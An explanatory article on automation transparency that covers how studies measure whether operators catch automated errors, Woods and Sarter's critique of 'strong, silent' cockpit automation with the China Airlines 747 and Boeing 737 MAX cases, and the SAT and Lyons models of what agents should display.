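# Automation transparency and whether explanations help operators catch errors

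## What counts as catching an automation's error, and how is it measured?

Automation transparency is the extent to which a person working with an automated system can see what the system is doing, what it plans to do, how it reached its conclusions and what it predicts will happen next. Engineers and psychologists study it mainly because a person (the operator) often has to notice when a machine that usually acts or advises correctly is wrong. The operator may be a soldier supervising several unmanned vehicles, a dermatologist reading a computer's assessment of a mole, or a moderator deciding whether an online review is genuine. Designers have long hoped that operators would catch more errors if the system showed more of its workings. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, partly because they have counted different things as success.

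Some automated systems act unless the operator steps in, while others, called decision aids, recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. When a system acts by itself, an operator who does nothing has in effect accepted its output, so an error can pass without anyone having considered it. Human-factors researchers describe two habits that let errors through. Complacency is checking automation less than its reliability warrants, and automation bias is following a recommendation instead of examining the case oneself. Both are hard to observe directly, but an experimenter can record whether the operator accepted an output and whether that output was right.

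### Transparency and explanation, reliance and trust

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. By this definition, a simple algorithm with readable code is not transparent if its interface shows the operator nothing. The report also introduced the SAT model, which sorts the information an agent can show into three levels. An explanation is narrower than transparency because it states or displays a reason for one output, such as the words in a hotel review that pushed a classifier towards labelling it fake. Showing a vehicle's planned route or a system's past accuracy adds transparency without explaining any single output.

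Reliance also needs to be distinguished from trust. Reliance is the behavior of following an output, whether or not it is right, while trust is an attitude towards the system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank advisor but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone who generally trusts an advisor can also reject a particular piece of advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

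Reported trust is only loosely related to actual reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust and reliance questionnaire correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendation at r = .425, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation in behavior unexplained. A questionnaire therefore cannot show whether an explanation helps people catch errors. Higher trust is also not always desirable. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

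### The possible outcomes

If an output is either right or wrong and the operator either accepts or rejects it, there are four combinations. The usage matrix in Chen and colleagues' report, however, has five rows. It takes the terms "misuse" and "disuse" from earlier work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. The last column below adds the terms now common in research on AI advice.

| System's output | Operator's response | Usage term | Signal-detection label | Reliance term |
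|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Hit | Correct reliance |
| Right | Overrides, and so errs | Disuse | Miss | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Overrides with the right answer | Proper disuse | Correct rejection | Error caught and corrected |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | False alarm | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Overrides with another wrong answer | Error | Error | Error caught, not corrected |

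The fifth row cannot occur in the most common kind of experiment, where there are only two possible answers and rejecting the wrong one selects the right one. With three or more, an operator can notice an error without correcting it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from a screening tool. A participant in such a task might rightly reject a suggestion of dengue but then choose influenza when the patient has a cold. This case counts as a success under error detection, the share of wrong outputs that operators reject, but as a failure under final accuracy. A study with more than two options should report both measures, since an explanation could plausibly improve one and not the other.

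### Discrimination and the tendency to accept

An operator can catch every error by rejecting every output, or follow all the correct advice by accepting every output, without being able to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers distinguish a signal from noise, separates that ability from the operator's general tendency to accept outputs.

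In the labeling that Chen and colleagues use, a right output is the signal. The hit rate is the share of right outputs that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts. Error detection is one minus the false-alarm rate. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formula for discrimination to decisions about advice:

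d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the operator accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. The response bias c is −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. It is negative when the operator leans towards accepting outputs and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

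The two can change independently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a decision aid handles 100 cases and gets 80 right, and that rejecting a wrong output always yields the right answer. An operator works through these cases without explanations and a comparable set with them.

| Invented example, 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 70 | 76 |
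| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Errors caught, of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 82 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Response bias, c | −0.58 | −1.08 |

Accuracy rises from 80 to 82, so a study that reported only accuracy would record a benefit, but the operator now catches 6 errors instead of 10. Discrimination has barely changed. The operator has become more willing to accept both correct and incorrect outputs, which raises overall accuracy because most outputs are correct.

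Whether explanations help depends on how often the aid is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the same acceptance rates, explanations would raise accuracy only if the aid were right in more than about 73 percent of cases. If it were right in 50 percent, they would lower accuracy from about 69 to 62.5 percent. In the example, explanations prevent six wrongful rejections and add four wrongful acceptances, so they do net harm if accepting an error is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a good output. In medicine or aviation, that ratio may be far higher.

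Schoeffer and colleagues prove that in two-option tasks, if people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and the AI beats chance, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of recommendations they accept. With an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, such people would score 50 percent on average if they accepted half its recommendations and 66 percent if they accepted nine-tenths. Their expected accuracy could never exceed the AI's own, but any intervention that made them accept more would look like an improvement. The same acceptance rate can also produce very different results. If seven of the AI's ten recommendations are right, someone who accepts seven may make anywhere from four to ten correct decisions, depending on which seven they accept.

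*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a pattern close to the invented one, in an experiment on advice that combines several kinds of data. Natural-language explanations raised the overall share of cases in which participants relied appropriately on the advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain to mean that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong. That caution seems justified, since the statistical test found no sign that explanations affected responses to the two differently.

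Some writers reverse the labels and treat the error as the signal, so that rejecting a wrong output is a hit. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe oversight as detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise describes monitoring as a search for cues of risky or faulty behavior. Reversing the labels flips the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. A "false alarm" in one paper may therefore be a "miss" in another, and readers comparing studies have to check which convention each uses.

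### Answering before and after the advice

Acceptance is often not a response to the advice, although the example above always treated it as one. A dermatologist who already thinks a mole is harmless when the computer classifies it as harmless has agreed with the computer but may not have relied on it at all. If the computer is wrong, a simple tally counts this as overreliance, even though the dermatologist would have made the same mistake alone.

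Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing a procedure from research on human advisors. Participants first answer unaided, then see the advice, then give a final answer. With two options there are eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, each right or wrong. The four in which the first answer matches the advice drop out, because nothing in them shows whether the advice had any influence. Two ratios summarize the rest:

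- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each participant saw 16 reviews, which the researchers chose so that the classifier's advice was wrong on half, although its overall accuracy was 86 percent. One group saw only the classifier's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that influenced it. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, which was at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, which was not significant.

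High self-reliance alone doesn't show that people are good at catching errors. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9 percent in the group without explanations as evidence that people could tell wrong advice from right, but alongside the other ratio it looks more like a general reluctance to change their answers. Those participants adopted about 30 percent of the right advice that contradicted them and about 28 percent of the wrong advice. Putting these group averages into the formula gives a d′ of roughly 0.04, or almost no discrimination. With highlighting, d′ is about 0.23, which is better but still small.

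Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance to switch in a much larger reanalysis, which pooled over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When a person's own answer conflicted with the AI's, people adopted right advice 34 percent of the time and rejected wrong advice 80 percent of the time. The rates of agreement are much higher across all cases, including those where the person already agreed with the AI. If nobody abandons an answer the AI confirms, as their model assumes, their averages imply that people ended up agreeing with about 82 percent of right advice and 55 percent of wrong advice. The same behavior can therefore look like reluctance to take advice or readiness to accept it, so any comparison between studies has to establish which cases the rates cover.

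Some studies don't collect a first answer. For three of the sources behind the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues had to estimate it by comparing people who received advice with a separate group who did not. This method works for averages but can't show what any one person would have answered without advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how appropriately people relied on AI advice, and 20 of them used the answer-first design at least in part. Researchers agreed much less on what to compute. Ten studies followed the older practice of counting acceptance of right and wrong advice across all cases, ten used the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues, and two classified the technology's influence on the final decision as beneficial or detrimental. Eight studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and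 eight how often they switched after seeing its advice, but neither number shows whether agreeing or switching was a good idea. This problem is probably worse in the wider literature, because the review excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

The answer-first design has its own drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first answer and resist advice they would otherwise have taken, and that many real jobs include no independent judgment before the machine's output appears. An operator watching an automated process, for example, makes no such judgment. The low switching rates above may be partly due to the design, and an experiment that shows advice from the start could find more overreliance with the same aid and the same people.

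### How many errors could anyone have caught?

A perfect score for error detection may be out of reach. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn to recognize, from random ones, which do not. Accepting a wrong output is not a lapse if it looks exactly like a right one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by comparing the participant with an ideal reasoner who has the same case, the same advice and the same first answer. It defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own, and leaves reliance undefined where the two match.

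The comparison first uses an ideal reasoner who must accept the same share of conflicting advice as the participant did but may choose which pieces. The gap between this reasoner's score and that of an unconstrained ideal reasoner is the loss from accepting too much or too little advice. The gap between the participant's score and the constrained reasoner's is the loss from accepting the wrong pieces, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. An explanation computed only from the case and the advice would not change what the ideal reasoner does, so the same standard applies to people with and without explanations.

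Guo and colleagues use "overreliance" for a rate of acceptance above the ideal, whereas most experimenters use it for any single acceptance of a wrong output. By Guo and colleagues' definition, a group relies too little if it accepts conflicting advice less often than the ideal reasoner would, even if most of its mistakes come from accepting bad advice. The more common meaning is the relevant one for catching errors, provided that a study also reports how much correct advice people rejected.

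All of these measures assume that someone can mark an output right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are often partly right, and that personal or ethical questions may have no agreed standard. If an operator accepts a page of sound advice containing one false sentence, the response can't be scored simply as a hit or a false alarm. Experimenters can score such answers claim by claim, or use only questions with a known answer, which tests a narrower range of tasks than people use these systems for.

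## What did David Woods mean by strong, silent automation?

David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who studies how people and machines work together, called automation "strong" and "silent" when it has wide authority to act but gives people little feedback about what it is doing. An autopilot, for example, continuously makes small corrections that the pilot may not notice. Woods's critique draws on an argument about aircraft that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman made in the late 1980s.

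### The autopilot and the first officer

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) thought that accidents in automated cockpits came from the equipment's intermediate level of intelligence, rather than from the common explanation of too much automation. The equipment could take over routine control, but it could not deal with every abnormality or keep the crew informed as a human colleague would.

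One of Norman's cases was a China Airlines 747 that lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific in February 1985. The uneven thrust pulled the plane to the right, and the autopilot compensated. By his account, it kept compensating until it reached its limit, which left the crew too little time to find the cause. The plane rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the captain regained control.

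According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), however, the captain knew about the engine. He watched the flight engineer try to revive it and heard him announce that it had failed. But he did not notice how hard the autopilot was working to keep the plane level. It had no control over the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left, at first by 6 to 10 degrees and eventually by about 23. The captain left the autopilot engaged for three minutes and 40 seconds while he concentrated on the falling airspeed, and for most of that time the compass heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The wheel would have shown him that the autopilot was losing control of the plane, but he did not regularly scan it and his hands were not on it.

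According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and over-reliance on the autopilot was a contributing factor. His training recommended disconnecting the autopilot when the trouble began, but he had not done so. The investigators also concluded, however, that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Norman therefore agrees with the NTSB about the mechanism, and they differ mainly over where to look for a remedy.

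Norman took another case from a voluntary report to NASA in 1987. Just after a three-engine airliner leveled off, the second officer saw the fuel level in tank 3 dropping, even though he was feeding all the engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. When he did, the plane began to roll. Fuel was streaming from one wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds. Without the second officer's remark about the gauge, the crew might have discovered the leak much later.

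Norman then asked what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, the flying is automated either way. But a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". That remark would have alerted the captain to the problem before anyone understood it, just as the second officer's puzzled comment about the fuel gauge led to the discovery of the leak.

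The comparison assumes a crew that talks, but in Norman's own third case the crew barely talked, and no automation was involved. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The captain had become incapacitated, and the first officer didn't realize it because the captain rarely answered him anyway. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem. Norman concluded that silence is dangerous whether it comes from a person or a machine. The Cape Cod case also shows that replacing the machine with a person doesn't guarantee the feedback he wanted.

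Woods argued that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A designer who has to build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished the job once it does so. Information for the crew seems optional until the device fails or reaches its limit.

### Where automation surprises come from

Nearly a decade later, Woods and Nadine Sarter argued in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998) that such cases were part of a wider pattern. They had spent several years interviewing and surveying pilots, reading incident reports and watching crews in flight simulators. They described parts of modern cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short".

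The pilots typically asked what the automation was doing, what it would do next, why it had done something and how they had got into a particular mode. A mode is a configuration that determines how the system responds to an instruction. A pilot who loses track of the mode can enter a command that would be correct in one mode but does something else in the current one. The system can also change modes by itself in response to sensor readings, its internal logic or its interpretation of an earlier input.

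Woods and Sarter, who had developed the idea with Charles Billings, call the result an automation surprise. It begins with a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is set to do. The gap may do no harm for some time. The crew discovers it when the plane passes the point where it should have started descending, or flies through the altitude where it should have leveled off.

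Crews usually noticed the gap only when the aircraft behaved unexpectedly, rather than from the displays that show the automation's state. By then the error has already changed the plane's path, and there may not be enough time to recover. A study that recorded only whether pilots eventually noticed would not distinguish an early correction from one made just before the plane would have hit the ground.

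Woods and Sarter found the potential for surprise greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from a person.
- The person has an incomplete or mistaken idea of how the automation works in different situations.
- The automation gives weak feedback about its activities and future behavior in relation to what is happening around it.

The second condition depends partly on training, and Woods and Sarter found that airlines struggled with it. Some taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on passenger flights. One training manager said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. Pilots' skill and improvised workarounds usually kept these weaknesses from causing harm, which may be one reason the weaknesses persisted.

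The automation also tends to demand most from people when they have least to spare. Woods and Sarter call the underlying relationship the escalation principle: as trouble grows or events speed up, people have to monitor, communicate and work out more. An interface that is slightly awkward on a quiet flight adds work when the crew is busiest. The China Airlines flight fits this description, although Woods and Sarter do not use it to illustrate the principle. The flight engineer was trying to restart the engine, the captain was fixed on the airspeed, and the first officer was asking air traffic control for a lower altitude. These were all reasonable tasks, but nobody was watching the wheel, and the plane had already begun to bank when the first officer looked up from the radio.

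### Three separate properties

"Strong", "silent" and "difficult to direct" describe different properties that people often conflate, and a system can have one without the others.

Strong automation can start actions by itself and has the authority to carry them out. It does not need to be especially intelligent or have full control of the machine. The autopilot on the China Airlines flight could not move the rudder, but it could hold a crippled plane nearly level for minutes without help. This delayed the visible signs of trouble until the autopilot reached its limits.

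Automation is silent when people cannot easily tell what it is doing and what it will do next, even if it displays a lot of data. Woods and Sarter distinguish data availability, which means only that information is present somewhere in the cockpit, from observability, which concerns the mental work needed to get meaning from it. As an example of low observability, they give the short labels on a pilot's main display that show the automation's current modes. The labels are accurate and directly in front of the pilot, but one pilot said that changes could always sneak in "unless you stare at it". Woods and Sarter's test for observability is whether a display helps people notice things they were not looking for.

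A system is difficult to direct when an operator can see that something is wrong but cannot readily change what the system does. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, treat observability and directability as basic requirements that designers must build in from the beginning. An operator needs to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect it smoothly.

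The 747's autopilot was silent but fairly easy to overrule, since the captain could disconnect it at any time. But he disconnected it late, when the aircraft was already rolling steeply to the right. Woods and Sarter describe this as a bumpy transfer of control. The automation compensates for a problem until it nears its limit, and a person who has not been following the problem has to take over when it is most advanced.

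### The Boeing 737 MAX

All three properties reappear in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing added so the new model would handle like its predecessor. MCAS could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, reconstruct the first crash, of Lion Air flight 610, from the pilots' point of view. A sensor on the left side of the plane was giving false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the computers on that side, including the one running MCAS, relied on it. As the plane left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the wing was about to lose lift, even though the plane was climbing.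 Alerts then showed that altitude and airspeed readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

When the crew retracted the flaps, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed, they armed MCAS, software they did not know existed. It acted on the false readings and began pushing the nose down. The captain countered each push with a thumb switch that moves the stabilizer, and MCAS activated again. After 21 activations he handed control to the first officer, who did not compensate enough, and the plane dived into the sea.

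MCAS was especially confusing because the usual way of stopping a runaway stabilizer did not work against it. On this aircraft, pulling back on the column normally stops the electric motor from driving the nose further down. Designers disabled that cutoff while MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to create forward pressure while a pilot was pulling back. The same pull therefore stopped the motor if the autopilot was moving the stabilizer, but not if MCAS was. Barshi and colleagues point out that the system was completely predictable to its designers but looked random to a pilot who could not tell which component was active. The pilot could not answer "what is it doing now?" or "what will it do next?"

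MCAS was strong in Woods's sense because it repeatedly moved a major control surface without an instruction. It was difficult but not impossible to direct, since the thumb switch worked as long as the captain kept using it. It was also silent, in that the crew needed to know what it was doing and it gave them no indication, even though the cockpit was full of noise and warnings. Barshi and colleagues stress that the crew's confusion began before MCAS activated. The alerts showed symptoms of the failed sensor, and the pilots had to decide which side's instruments to trust. The constant shaking may also have made it harder for the captain to feel the forward pressure on the column.

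The flight also goes against Norman's picture of the helpful human partner. The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up and apparently never mentioned it, even when he handed over control, so the first officer may not have known how much correction the plane needed. For a few minutes, the captain acted like the autopilot in Norman's fuel-leak case, compensating successfully without telling anyone.

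Telling crews that a system exists may not be enough either. Barshi and colleagues note that the Ethiopian Airlines pilots supposedly knew about MCAS and had received refresher training in the procedure for disabling it. They suggest that conspicuously indicating the active mode, adding an alert or improving education could bring pilots' understanding into line with the machine's logic, but they do not compare these remedies.

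### Does the evidence support the critique?

Norman pointed out that the information was technically present in all three of his cases, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by adding more. The autopilots turned the real control wheel, where any member of the crew could have seen it. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA Boeing 727 simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. He was busy with normal cockpit work, and everyone agreed afterwards that the wheel was not a very noticeable cue.

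According to the NTSB's reconstruction of the 747 accident, the plane was passing through a right bank of 20 degrees by the time the captain began to intervene, and it went beyond 45 degrees before he disconnected the autopilot. The instrument that showed this was working and sat directly beside the airspeed indicator he was staring at, but he did not see it. He could easily have missed another dial showing the autopilot's wheel position too, though he might have noticed a spoken remark. The first officer eventually told him that the plane was banking right, but by then the upset was under way.

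The cases give good reason to distinguish data from feedback, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular kind of feedback would have worked. They are reconstructions of events that investigators and researchers chose because something had gone wrong. Accident files leave out the flights on which a pilot noticed a drifting wheel and dealt with it, and those on which an extra warning would have interrupted the crew needlessly, so they cannot be used to calculate rates of error detection or false alarms. Woods and Sarter's interviews and simulator sessions show the same breakdowns in ordinary operations, mostly without serious consequences. But the statements they report are paraphrases that illustrate a pattern, and their paper does not test an improved display against an existing one.

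Woods and Sarter also recognize the problem of hindsight. Reviewers who know how a flight ended can easily pick out the crucial reading and wonder how anyone missed it. Woods and Sarter use this reaction as a test for a "going sour" accident, in which people and automation together turn a minor, recoverable event into a serious one. Critics of a design, like critics of a pilot, can wrongly assume that the cue they now know to be important would have stood out among all the others.

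Much of the disagreement is about what kind of failure an automation surprise is. Dekker's *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (2019) distinguishes two approaches to preventing such surprises. One judges an individual's thinking against a norm, while the other treats people and automation as making sense of a situation together. The NTSB's finding that the captain failed to monitor his instruments is close to the individual approach. Woods and Sarter take the joint approach and explicitly refuse to replace "pilot error" with "designer error", because a failure always requires several contributors. This makes their critique more realistic but harder to test. If training, workload, crew communication and interface design all contributed, investigators cannot tell from an accident how much a better interface alone would have changed.

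### Feedback on behavior and a way to redirect

Woods and Sarter proposed displays that would provide the kind of information their crews lacked. The displays would highlight changes as well as the current configuration, show what should happen next and when, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. Their model was the moving map, which shows a plane's position and planned route in one picture. They considered a similar display for vertical navigation much harder to design, since the pilot has to follow the plane's path through space and time.

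Woods and Sarter want automation that compensates for trouble to signal when it is struggling, when it is taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority, and when two agents are competing for the same control surface. A simple alarm at a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late. A tone that sounded whenever the automation adjusted the aircraft's trim would soon become a nuisance, because it would sound for every routine adjustment. They propose feedback that builds up in stages, and they would use prototypes and crew-performance data to decide how prominent each stage should be. They also warn against adding a new indicator after every accident, because each one competes with the others for the crew's attention.

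Norman had seen part of this problem in 1989. He wrote that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual wheel corrections or a particular kind of fuel loss, but the next anomaly would be in another system, where nobody had thought to program for it. He believed a general solution would need machines that could reason about the whole aircraft and raise a concern as naturally as a colleague does, and he said nobody yet knew how to build them.

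This kind of feedback describes the automation's behavior in relation to its limits, rather than justifying a recommendation. Highlighted words in a hotel review bear on whether to accept a verdict, but the crew of the 747 had no verdict to consider. If the autopilot had explained that it was turning the wheel to keep the wings level, the explanation would have been correct but of little use. The captain needed to know that the correction was growing and how much more the autopilot could apply. He could have checked that information against the wheel in front of him.

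The two kinds of information do overlap. Pilots asked why the automation had done something as well as what it was doing, and Woods and Sarter include a machine's reasoning in what people should be able to see. In Jessie Chen's later SAT model, reasoning is a separate level. But Woods and Sarter say that seeing a machine's reasoning is not enough. Users who can see what is wrong with a machine's solution are not much better off if they can only accept it or take over the whole task by hand.

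They found this all-or-nothing arrangement in space operations and electronic troubleshooting as well as in aviation, and considered it a poor way to combine people and machines. Either the machine continues without the benefit of what the person knows about the situation, or the person takes over a deteriorating situation without the machine's help. They wanted operators to be able to intervene at different levels, sometimes specifying part of a solution in detail and sometimes giving a general correction while the automation handled the rest. On this view, an operator who has caught an error also needs a way to correct it without losing what the automation was doing properly.

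## What should an automated agent show its operator?

Woods and Sarter described what feedback should do for a crew but left designers to decide what to put on the screen. The most influential guide to that decision is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. It covers military operators who supervise agents, meaning robots and software that pursue goals with some independence.

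### Three levels of information

Level 1 of the model is the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is its prediction of what will happen, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the prediction.

This division follows Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, gives the example of a pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, works out what they are probably trying to do and judges how likely they are to attack. The SAT levels describe what an interface has to show an operator to give them the same kinds of knowledge about an agent.

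The SAT model takes part of its content from Rao and Georgeff's beliefs-desires-intentions framework, which describes a software agent by the information it holds about the world (beliefs), the goals it could pursue (desires) and the goals it has committed to (intentions). The model puts desires and intentions in Level 1 and beliefs in Level 2. This separation helps in finding errors, because an agent can pursue the right goal on the basis of a false belief.

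John Lee's framework for trust covers the automation's purpose (why designers built it), its process (how it works) and its performance. In 2012 Lee proposed that interfaces show all three, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator. These parts do not exactly match the SAT levels. Chen and colleagues give an agent's past performance as an example of both Level 2 and Level 3 information, so two designers could both follow the model and put the same chart at different levels.

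### A robot that leaves its route

One project applied the model to the Autonomous Squad Member, a small robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and finds its own way to a rally point. Army researchers studied it in simulation. If the robot turns off the shortest path, a soldier with no display cannot tell whether this is a fault or part of its plan.

A Level 1 display shows the robot's goal, its planned route and how much of the task it has completed, so the soldier can compare the plan with the order. If the robot has misinterpreted the order and is heading for the wrong rally point, the soldier can see the mistake before the robot gets there. But if the destination is right, the soldier still doesn't know whether the detour makes sense.

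For Level 2, the 2014 design placed icons on a map to mark hazards, favorable conditions and missing information. A hazard icon might mark rough ground where the robot could overheat, a green eye might mark an unobstructed view, and a blue cell tower might mark a place where the robot needed more data on signal strength. The icons let the soldier check the reason for the detour. A soldier who has just walked across the supposedly rough ground may know that it is firm, and can reject the detour.

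Level 3 adds the expected arrival time and use of resources. In a later version of the display, red blocks beside an icon showed how much of a resource the robot was predicted to lose. One solid block and one half-transparent block meant that a small loss was certain and a larger one possible. These predictions let the soldier see in advance that a well-justified detour might still drain the battery or make the squad late. The soldier can compare a prediction with the mission's requirements as soon as the agent makes it, but can verify it only later, against what happened.

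Seeing an agent's reasoning can also help the operator find a fault in a plan that looks sensible. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe a planning agent that takes three constraints into account. The operator has intelligence reports that the agent lacks, knows from them that one of the constraints is unimportant, and tells the agent to ignore it. If the display showed only the finished plan, the operator might not realize that a better one was available.

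The same kind of information can prevent the opposite mistake, which is overriding the planner when it is right. In a proposed display for a planner that manages several unmanned vehicles, larger icons stand for vehicles that will arrive sooner and more solid icons for vehicles better equipped for the task. An operator who saw only that the planner had not chosen the closest vehicle might override that decision without realizing that the vehicle lacked the necessary equipment.

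### Leaving levels out, and lowering trust

The SAT levels are separate kinds of information, unlike the levels in Endsley's theory, where awareness builds up from one to the next. Chen and colleagues did not expect every display to include all three SAT levels. When time is short, they suggest, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. The experiments on the squad robot and the multi-vehicle planner did not test this combination because they added the levels cumulatively, so anyone who saw projections also saw the reasoning.

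Later work has also tended to overlook Chen and colleagues' prediction that transparency should lower trust in an unreliable agent. Higher trust ratings support their model only where people previously trusted the agent less than its reliability warranted. Yet Bhaskara's summary of the model lists improved subjective trust as an expected benefit, alongside better calibration, meaning a closer match between trust and reliability.

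Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues go further and suggest that transparency can increase trust in less reliable systems. An agent that reveals its uncertainty shows operators that it can recognize its own limits. This is compatible with the 2014 prediction if operators come to trust the agent's warnings but doubt the plans those warnings accompany. A single rating of trust in the agent would combine trust in its warnings with trust in its plans.

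### From information to better decisions

Chen and colleagues assume that the display affects the operator's performance through a chain of effects. They report no experiment of their own and end by calling for tests, so the links in this chain are best read as hypotheses, some better supported than others.

| Link in the chain | What it assumes | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Information leads to understanding | The operator has time to read the display and interprets it correctly | Earlier studies of graphical displays support it, but people often misjudge probabilities |
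| Understanding leads to calibrated trust | People adjust their trust to fit what they learn | Chen and colleagues consider it likely; it needs testing |
| Calibrated trust leads to correct use | Trust guides the decision about each output | An assumption, and a doubtful one for single cases |
| Correct use leads to better performance | An operator who overrides a wrong output has a better answer | Nearly true by definition when there are only two options |

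The link from trust to correct use seems the weakest for catching errors. Suppose an agent is right 80 percent of the time and its operator knows this. The operator's trust is perfectly calibrated, but they can't use it to tell which fifth of the outputs is wrong. The soldier who knows that the ground is firm can use that understanding to reject the detour, whatever they think of the robot in general.

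Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, also object to treating transparency mainly as a solution to a trust problem. They point out that trust has many sources besides the information on a display, and that designers expect transparency to do more than calibrate trust. For example, the pilots Woods and Sarter interviewed would have needed to know what the automation was doing no matter how much they trusted it.

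An experiment that varies the display and measures only the accuracy of the final decision cannot show which link was responsible. Bhaskara therefore called for research on the psychological processes behind the effects of transparency.

### Lyons's model and communication in both directions

The 2014 model covers only what an operator needs to know about an agent. A year earlier, Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had proposed a wider scheme for people working with robots. Earlier studies had used "transparency" for narrower things, such as an explanation of a robot's unexpected behavior or information about a system's reliability. Lyons divided the subject into six "models", four about the robot and its surroundings and two about the person:

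- Intentional: what the robot is for and the general principles it follows, including whether it can override a person.
- Task: its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors.
- Analytical: how it reaches decisions.
- Environment: what it has detected about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.
- Teamwork: which tasks belong to the robot and which to the person, and how much autonomy the robot has at the moment.
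- Human state: what it has detected about the person's workload, emotions or fatigue.

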